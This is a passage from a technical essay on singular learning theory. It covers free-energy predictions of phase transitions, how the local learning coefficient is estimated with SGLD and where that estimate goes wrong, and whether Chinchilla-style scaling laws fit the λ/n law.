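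- The curvatures lower the hexagon's constant by a further 3.2 relative to the pentagon's.
- The number of ways to order the inputs around each polygon and the effect of rotating it nearly cancel.

Together these change Δc from +2.8 to about −4.8, and the predicted crossing drops from 601 to about 110.

The paper's tabulated losses also omit the factor of ½ that its likelihood puts in front of the squared error. If the simulations used the likelihood as written, the published calculation should have given a crossing near 1,300, and the calculation with the fuller constant should have given one near 220.

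The fuller constant does not give a reliable prediction either, because the expansion is not yet accurate at these sample sizes. At n = 600, moving the pentagon's unused weights directly toward one corner, to twice the distance of the free region's edge, adds a penalty of only about 1.3 nats. The free region is therefore effectively much larger than its limiting size, which favors the pentagon and delays the crossing.

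In this model, an error of one nat moves the published crossing by about 55 examples, and sampling noise in the loss difference is about 4 nats for a single dataset of 600 examples. The experiment supports the predicted order of the polygons, with simple solutions giving way to more accurate ones, but it does not show that the formula can locate a transition to within a few percent at a few hundred examples.

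### Later tests

Later work has not repeated this comparison in a large network. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested a different prediction, that the time a network takes to change solutions depends exponentially on the free energy difference. It estimated that difference from the loss and λ̂, without a constant term.

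Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked, memorizing the training examples before generalizing. The logarithm of the delay fell as the free energy difference increased, but the fit was weak. He considers the negative slope consistent with his hypothesis, although the equation as printed implies a positive slope when the effective inverse temperature is positive. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on how he detected transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

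These experiments measure when gradient descent moves between solutions, which can differ from the order in which the Bayesian posterior does. Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the posterior does.

*Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) looked for transitions in network posteriors directly. It reconstructed the distribution of the total training loss under the posterior, where two competing phases with different losses would appear as two peaks. An artificial test problem produced such peaks, but there was no evidence of a transition in the network architectures and tasks tried. Two solutions with nearly equal training loss would share a peak, so this search could miss the case that matters most for generalization, where a correct function and a wrong one both fit the data.

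### Does the infinite-data limit explain generalization?

In 2023 Joar Skalse argued on LessWrong that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. One of his objections is that generalizing in the limit of infinite data does not distinguish neural networks from many other learners. Classical learning theory already guarantees that a learner which minimizes training error will generalize, given enough data, if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way.

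The classical guarantee is quantitatively much weaker. It requires on the order of VC dimension/ε² examples to come within ε of the best achievable error rate, which is around 10¹⁰ examples for a VC dimension of a million and ε = 0.01. If the λ/n law applied, a network with λ = 5,000 would reach a test error of 0.01 nats at 500,000 examples. The two measures of error differ, but the law would be far more informative wherever it holds.

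In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré replied with the related point that the theory describes the average case as well as the worst case. He also accepted that many people care about finite-sample behavior and double descent, which the theory does not currently address. In *All of Liam Carroll's Comments + Replies*, Carroll suggested that Skalse's criticism applied to the theory's proponents, including Carroll, since Watanabe makes no claims about deep learning in practice.

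Skalse's other main objection is that the learning coefficient λ depends on how parameters map to functions, so one can design a model in which an implausible function has a lower λ than a plausible one. This objection would hold even if the asymptotic formula were exact. An explanation of generalization therefore also has to show that the functions that occur in real problems have low λ in neural networks.

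Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and a coauthor of the superposition study, largely agreed. He distinguished how a model with a huge number of parameters can generalize at all from why neural networks do so on real data. He thought the theory came close to explaining the first, provided the large-n limit is appropriate, but was far from explaining the second.

Murfet said that the validity of the asymptotics is an empirical question. He cited the superposition study as a case where the formula had worked surprisingly well at low n, but left open whether it would help with large models and their training datasets.

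### The 2026 exchange

The discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* made the disagreement more precise. The critic guessed that correct generalization comes before the leading terms dominate, with weak confidence for Bayesian networks in general, fairly strong confidence for mildly overparameterized ones, and strong confidence for the infinite-width limit.

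The theory's defender conceded that lower-order terms might contribute more at a given n and that nobody can rule this out in advance. But the defender objected to calling the theory one of infinite data, because most of its mathematics concerns the difference between the training loss on a finite sample and the population loss. On this view, the geometry of the population loss influences learning at ordinary sample sizes.

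The critic doubted that experiments always measure the true λ, since the estimate λ̂ might be far from it. Vaintrob's argument about the tanh network is also a reason for this doubt. The critic also described a learning rule that the formula doesn't fit well. The rule keeps every network whose outputs on the training data are within a fixed distance of the labels and discards the rest.

Under this rule, the networks that fit every possible input to the required precision generally fill a region of positive prior volume. The learning coefficient is then zero, and only the constant term of the free energy remains, which equals minus the logarithm of that volume. If two functions both fit the data so far, their posterior odds are the ratio of their prior volumes.

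### What a calculation can settle

The critic's guess concerns the sizes of terms, so a calculation can test it in any model where both regions have a known prior volume. One such model is the earlier one, whose output is the average of 1,000 standard normal weights. The set of weights that gives the correct output of 1 and the set that gives 0 both have λ = ½, so Δλ is zero. The correct set has a loss lower by ½ and a constant term higher by 500, so their free energies cross at exactly n = 1,000. By n = 10,000, the excess loss of the average prediction has fallen below 1% of its starting value.

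The guess is right in this model, since the constant determines when the correct output becomes preferred and λ doesn't affect the choice. The expansion also gives the right crossing if it includes the constant. Someone who compared only losses and learning coefficients would expect the correct output to be preferred from the first example.

More realistic calculations are becoming possible. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) describes the best achievable generalization of a two-layer network whose weights are all trained, when n grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The paper assumes that the learner is given the form of the network that generated the data, and it leaves mismatched learners to future work.

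The critic also mentioned a joint result with Vaintrob, not yet fully worked out, that would prove generalization for certain priors without using local geometry. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a post with slides from a talk, presents a result of this type: a Bayesian neural network of any size needs little data to learn a function that a small circuit can compute.

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves a related result for fully connected networks whose inputs are bit strings. If a small network of W neurons can compute the target accurately, the prior gives the accurate region appreciable probability. The proof builds a distribution over neurons that imitates the small network and departs from the prior by an amount that grows only polynomially in W. It uses prior probability at a fixed accuracy, so it does not need the rate at which the volume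 shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. The argument also depends on how the prior scales with width, because the same network reduces to kernel learning under the scaling that leaves features fixed.

For a trained language model, no one can yet calculate Δc between two candidate solutions. Estimating λ at each solution is not enough, because two regions with the same λ can differ by hundreds of nats in log prior volume. To measure Δc, an experiment would have to estimate the ratio of posterior masses at several sample sizes and fit Δλ and Δc together. It would also need a sampler that can move between the two regions, and a sampler already failed to do this at 4,000 examples in a network with 18 parameters.

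## What measurements on networks show

No one can compute the free energy of a large network directly, but researchers can estimate the network's learning coefficient by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises. They can also check whether test loss follows the λ/n law as they add data.

### How the estimator works

The estimated coefficient for trained weights w\*, as Lau and colleagues define it, is

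**λ̂ = nβ × (average training loss of the sampled weights − training loss at w\*).**

The samples come from a density proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|²). The inverse temperature β sets the weight given to the data, and the localization strength γ keeps the samples near w\*.

The standard choice of inverse temperature is β = 1/log n. In the asymptotic regime, the average total excess loss is about λ/β, which at this β equals the complexity λ log n. Watanabe used this fact to estimate the free energy from a single temperature, and Lau and colleagues adapted his method to the neighborhood of one solution. They conjecture that the Gaussian penalty leaves λ unchanged for suitable γ, but have not proved it.

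If the population loss replaces the training loss, λ̂ is the effective learning coefficient λ(s) at s = nβ, with the Gaussian penalty as the prior. For a million examples at the standard temperature, nβ is about 72,000, so the estimate describes the loss at the resolution given by 72,000 examples rather than a million.

### A test for the asymptotic regime

In the asymptotic regime λ(s) no longer depends on s, so λ̂ should stay constant when nβ changes. The table shows this test for four of the earlier examples, using the population loss and the same priors as before. The columns are for a million examples at 0.1, 1 and 10 times the standard β.

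| Model | nβ = 7,200 | nβ = 72,000 | nβ = 720,000 | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network, 128 hidden units | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| K = x²y² | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| K = 0.001w² + w⁴ | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 100 fixed features, eigenvalues e^(−j) | 4.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 50 |

The linear network passes the test, and the fixed-feature model clearly fails it. For K = x²y², the estimate changes by only 7% over a hundredfold range of nβ, but the middle value is 15% below λ. The third model can be more misleading, because its estimate stays within about 6% of 0.26 between nβ = 100 and nβ = 10,000. That value is close to the learning coefficient of w⁴ and about half the true λ.

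If the sampling is accurate, a clear change in λ̂ as nβ varies rules out the asymptotic regime. A flat λ̂ shows only that the slope is constant over the range tested, and gives no information about the constant term. In Vaintrob's sampling experiment on the tanh network, λ̂ kept rising with nβ, so the network failed this test.

### Sampling error

Most researchers draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights down the loss gradient on a small batch of examples, pulls them back toward w\* and adds Gaussian noise whose variance equals the step size ε.

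A calculation for a single direction shows what can go wrong. Suppose the loss rises as hw²/2, where h is the curvature. If the sampler runs long enough with small steps, this direction contributes

**½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)**

to λ̂. It adds nearly ½ if h is well above γ/(nβ) and almost nothing if h is well below. When h is below this threshold in every direction, λ̂ is roughly nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures. It then measures average sharpness rather than λ.

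The sampler also takes time to spread out. After T steps from w\*, the variance in this direction reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−εT(nβh + γ)) of its final value, so λ̂ is too low if the steps are too few or too small. Large steps inflate the variance in steep directions by a factor of 1/(1 − ε(nβh + γ)/4), which makes λ̂ too high. To keep both errors below 10%, the largest value of nβh + γ can be at most about T/6 times the smallest. A chain of 3,000 steps allows a ratio of about 500, but a network's curvatures may span a much wider range.

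Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the loss stops rising, because even a slow upward slope can mean a significant underestimate. They choose the step size using the acceptance rate of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a related sampler that rejects some steps to correct numerical errors.

They also compared SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two gave similar estimates at every sample size from 100 to 100,000, which is good evidence that small batches did little harm. However, both samplers used the same step size, so the comparison could miss directions that both explored too slowly.

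*From Global to Local* compares samplers on deep linear networks and finds that adaptive ones, which adjust the step size for each weight, estimate λ best. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses an adaptive sampler on transformers. Adjusting each weight's step size reduces the problem of unequal curvatures but doesn't remove it, because the steep and flat directions usually combine many weights.

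The randomness of the dataset matters much less when λ is large. In the limit, it adds an error to λ̂ of order √(λ/(2 log n)), which is about 13 for λ = 5,000 and a million examples.

If λ̂ changes with the step size or chain length while nβ and the localization strength γ stay fixed, the cause is sampling error. If λ̂ is stable under those changes but varies with nβ, the shape of the loss differs across scales. Raising γ in proportion to nβ would keep λ̂ constant in any quadratic model, whether or not the model had reached its asymptotic regime. A better check is to make γ small enough that halving it doesn't change λ̂, as long as the sampler stays near w\*.

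### Networks with known coefficients

Deep linear networks provide the strongest evidence that the estimator works, because Aoyagi's theorem gives their exact λ. Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to about 100 million weights. They used 100,000 examples for the two smallest classes and a million for the rest. The estimates followed the exact values across the whole range of sizes, whether the sampler started at the true weights or at weights found by training.

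The largest networks had about 100 weights per example. Having more parameters than data therefore does not by itself prevent λ̂ from matching λ. But several features of the experiment made agreement easier:

- The labels had no noise, so there was nothing for the network to memorize.
- The inputs ranged from −10 to 10, and the true weights were standard normal whatever the layer width. Both choices make the loss rise steeply when the network's output is wrong.
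- About half the true weight matrices had reduced rank, with the unused singular values exactly zero rather than merely small.
- Each example in the largest class supplied 500 to 3,000 output values, and a million examples covered every input direction many times over.

Under these conditions, the training loss is close to the population loss, and the parameter directions that affect the loss are clearly separated from those that do not. Networks trained on natural data usually have neither advantage.

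Local coefficients can differ from the global one, and they are harder to compute exactly. The benchmark in *From Global to Local* goes up to 100 million weights for specially chosen parameters but only to about 10,000 for generic ones, because finding their exact coefficients means solving a series of integer optimization problems.

Lakkapragada ran a smaller test on linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, using 500 examples. The exact learning coefficient for these networks is 100r − 0.5r². His fit to the estimates contained the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², which are 13% and 14% too small in magnitude, respectively. The widest network had 20,000 weights, 40 times the number of examples.

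Lakkapragada also estimated λ for polynomial regression with degrees up to about 1,000, and got values below half the number of coefficients. The estimates were lower when the inputs came from a narrower interval. He concludes that restricting the inputs creates singularities, because different polynomials might agree on the interval. But two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, so the model remains regular and λ is still half the number of coefficients.

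A better explanation is that some parameter directions are too flat to detect. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 moves the prediction by less than one millionth. With his 500 examples, his γ of 1 and the standard temperature, an accurate sampler would give a λ̂ below 2 at any degree, although the true λ at degree 1,000 is 500.5. A λ̂ far below half the parameter count is therefore not evidence that a model is singular.

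### Estimates for nonlinear networks

Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1.86 million weights on MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits. Over 80 training runs, λ̂ was around 1,000, about 0.1% of half the number of weights. Entropy-SGD, an optimizer that seeks wide low-loss regions, produced lower estimates than ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

The chains in this experiment had 400 steps, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 100. The flattest directions had reached only a third of their final variance when sampling stopped, according to the single-direction calculation. The estimate of 1,000 is useful for comparing the two optimizers under the same settings, but the true λ could be much larger.

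The same researchers trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered λ̂ and raised test accuracy. No one knows the true λ for this architecture, so these results only compare estimates between networks. With 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the standard temperature, the sampler comes close to equilibrium only in directions with a curvature of about 0.4 or more. If localization were the only limit, it could resolve curvatures down to about 0.0002. Chain length is therefore the main limit on resolution, and a longer run could give a different λ̂.

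A prediction about how λ grows with network size provides another kind of test. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives a formula for networks with squared activations that learn addition modulo a prime p. With K hidden units, a generic solution has

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

The estimates for trained networks grew linearly in both p and K, as predicted. But the networks have 3pK weights, so λ for a regular model, which is half the parameter count, would also grow linearly in p and K. The two values are also nearly equal. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, compared with 81,408 for a regular model. Linear growth is therefore not evidence for the formula over parameter counting.

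The formula also gives a value of λ above the upper limit at this size. The full addition table has 53³ output values, so λ at a generic solution can be at most half that number, or about 74,400. The derivation assumes that the data can identify every entry of the network's quadratic form, but the table has too few inputs for that.

In the same paper, λ̂ rises while the network memorizes, then falls as the network begins to generalize. Until the end of that transition, λ̂ closely follows the sum of the curvatures, as the single-direction formula predicts when localization dominates. Afterwards, λ̂ keeps falling to a plateau while the sum of the curvatures rises. This is also consistent with the formula, because a direction adds at most ½ to λ̂, however steep it becomes.

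### Estimates for language models

For language models, researchers usually set nβ to a value at which the sampler works well, rather than to n/log n. The table shows three such choices. Its last column is γ/(nβ), the curvature at which a direction makes half its full contribution to λ̂.

| Model sampled | nβ | γ | Half-contribution curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers for in-context linear regression | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
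| Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 300 | 50,000 | 167 |

The first row comes from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), the second from Chen and Murfet's *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), and the third from *Patterning in Practice* (2026). *Patterning in Practice* samples the same kind of local posterior but estimates susceptibilities instead of λ̂. Susceptibilities measure how a model responds to changes in its data.

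Pythia-6.9B was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments). At the standard temperature, nβ would be about 11 billion, roughly a billion times the value used. Even if each unit of n were a 2,048-token passage, the estimates would reflect a scale of only about 20,000 tokens. They may be useful for tracking changes in a model, but they cannot show whether λ log n describes its free energy at the full training size.

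Lau and colleagues made a similar choice for a transformer with 3.36 million weights. They trained it on about 5 billion tokens but set β to 1/log 100, where 100 was the training batch size. The estimates were a small fraction of the parameter count and varied little over ten training runs. This consistency is evidence against large random errors, but it does not rule out a bias shared by all ten runs.

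Chen and Murfet give a theoretical reason why temperature should matter. They decompose the distribution of text into modes, which are patterns ranked by strength. For a pair of tokens that occur only with each other, the strength is the square root of the pair's probability, so rare pairs are weak modes. Their theorem compares the full distribution with a simplified one that leaves out the weak modes. If the model's log-probabilities and gradients barely respond to the difference between the two distributions, λ̂ is almost the same for both. The bound on the difference in λ̂ grows with nβ, so weaker modes can affect λ̂ when nβ is higher.

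The definition of λ̂ assumes that w\* is a local minimum of the population loss, which is unlikely for a language model that is still improving. The theory could also resolve this problem, since Chen and Murfet suggest that w\* may be much closer to a minimum of the simplified loss, which contains only the patterns the model has learned.

The theorem requires γ to exceed nβ times the largest curvature. With the Pythia settings, every curvature would have to be below 30, but Chen and Murfet cite a maximum of about 150 for a much smaller image network. In the quadratic approximation, the condition also keeps every direction below half its full contribution, so λ̂ cannot equal λ. The theorem supports reading λ̂ as a measurement at a chosen resolution, but not as an estimate of the limiting coefficient.

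Chen and Murfet wrote in 2025 that the effect of varying β in transformers "has not yet been well-studied" beyond choosing settings. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* varies nβ to find settings where λ̂ does not depend on the step size, which checks for sampling error. The flatness test needs another sweep over nβ, with accurate sampling at each value. The evidence from large language models does not yet include such a sweep.

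### Does learning capacity level off?

Chen and colleagues report that the learning capacity of their trained networks "freezes" at both the smallest and largest sample sizes. At small n, different architectures have about the same capacity, since the data constrain few directions in any of them. At large n, the capacity of most architectures levels off at different values, as the asymptotic formula predicts. Two exceptions were AllCNN, a convolutional network, and an LSTM, a recurrent language model.

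The LSTM with 14 million weights had a capacity of about 14,800 after training on 2 million tokens. The capacity of a fully connected network with 78,902 weights fell from about 1,117 to 70 as the inputs became closer to low-dimensional.

The leveling off at large n is weaker evidence than it looks, even though a polynomial fit gave similar results to the S-shaped one. If the capacity C stays constant from n onward, unlimited data can lower the test loss by only C/n. For a simple recurrent language model, C was about 5,800 at 2 million tokens, so unlimited text would lower its test loss of 5.53 by only 0.003 nats. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, unlimited images would lower the loss from 0.43 to only 0.31.

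The recurrent model's figure is unlikely to be a limit on what it could learn from more data. A flat learning curve can also result from a fixed training procedure that stops making use of extra data. A constant C implies that test loss falls as 1/n toward some floor, but that floor may be higher than the lowest loss the network can achieve.

### Tokens per parameter in language models

Image classifiers often have far more weights than examples. ResNet18 has 11.7 million weights, or 234 for each CIFAR-10 training image. Large language models are usually the other way round, as figures published by their developers show:

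| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 153 |
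| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 |

Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B use only some of their weights for each token, so counting only active weights would raise their ratios. None of these models is overparameterized under the definition n ≤ d. But the examples with small eigenvalues show that the asymptotic regime may not begin until n is many times larger than d.

### A check from learning curves

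In the asymptotic regime, n times the excess test loss equals λ, which is at most d/2. Published scaling laws make it possible to test this limit for language models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the test loss as a constant, plus a term that falls with the number of parameters, plus a term that falls with the number of training tokens:

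data term = 410.7 / n^0.28.

In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same experiments and obtained 2,085 / n^0.366. Neither paper compares these terms with a learning coefficient, so the comparison below is a new calculation. It uses Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Data term, nats per token | 0.163 | 0.075 |
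| n × data term | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Largest possible λ, d/2 | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Increase in n × data term when n doubles | 65% | 55% |

The product is about 6.5 times the limit with the original fit and three times with the refit. It also grows with n, but the formula requires it to stay constant. Taken at face value, these numbers put Chinchilla outside the asymptotic regime, even at 20 tokens per parameter.

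Summing the data term over sample sizes up to 1.4 trillion tokens gives a total complexity of about 3.2 × 10¹¹ nats with the original fit and 1.7 × 10¹¹ with the refit. For a regular model of this size, the leading term, (d/2) log n, is 9.8 × 10¹¹ nats. The total is therefore a third or less of what the leading term predicts, even though its slope at 1.4 trillion tokens, the excess loss, is higher than the regular formula allows.

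This check has several weak points. Training produces a single set of weights rather than a Bayesian average. For the best-fitting weights of a regular model that cannot represent the true distribution, n times the excess loss tends to ½ tr(IJ⁻¹), which can be larger than d/2. The fitted term may also include loss from imperfect optimization, since a model trained on fewer tokens takes fewer steps. A sum of two power laws may be the wrong functional form, and the two fits disagree by a factor of two.

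The comparison with d/2 is suggestive at best, because tokens are not independent examples. If only one token in seven counted as independent, the product from the original fit would fall just below d/2. With the refit, it would fall below d/2 if about one token in three counted as independent.

The growth of the product is harder to explain this way, because dividing n by a fixed factor does not change the exponent. An asymptotic λ/n law would need an exponent of 1, but the fitted exponents are 0.28 and 0.37. Rosso and colleagues find that the posterior variance approaches a 1/n decline in networks approximated as linear in their weights. For Chinchilla's loss to follow a 1/n law at 1.4 trillion tokens, most of the fitted data term would have to come from something other than estimation error.
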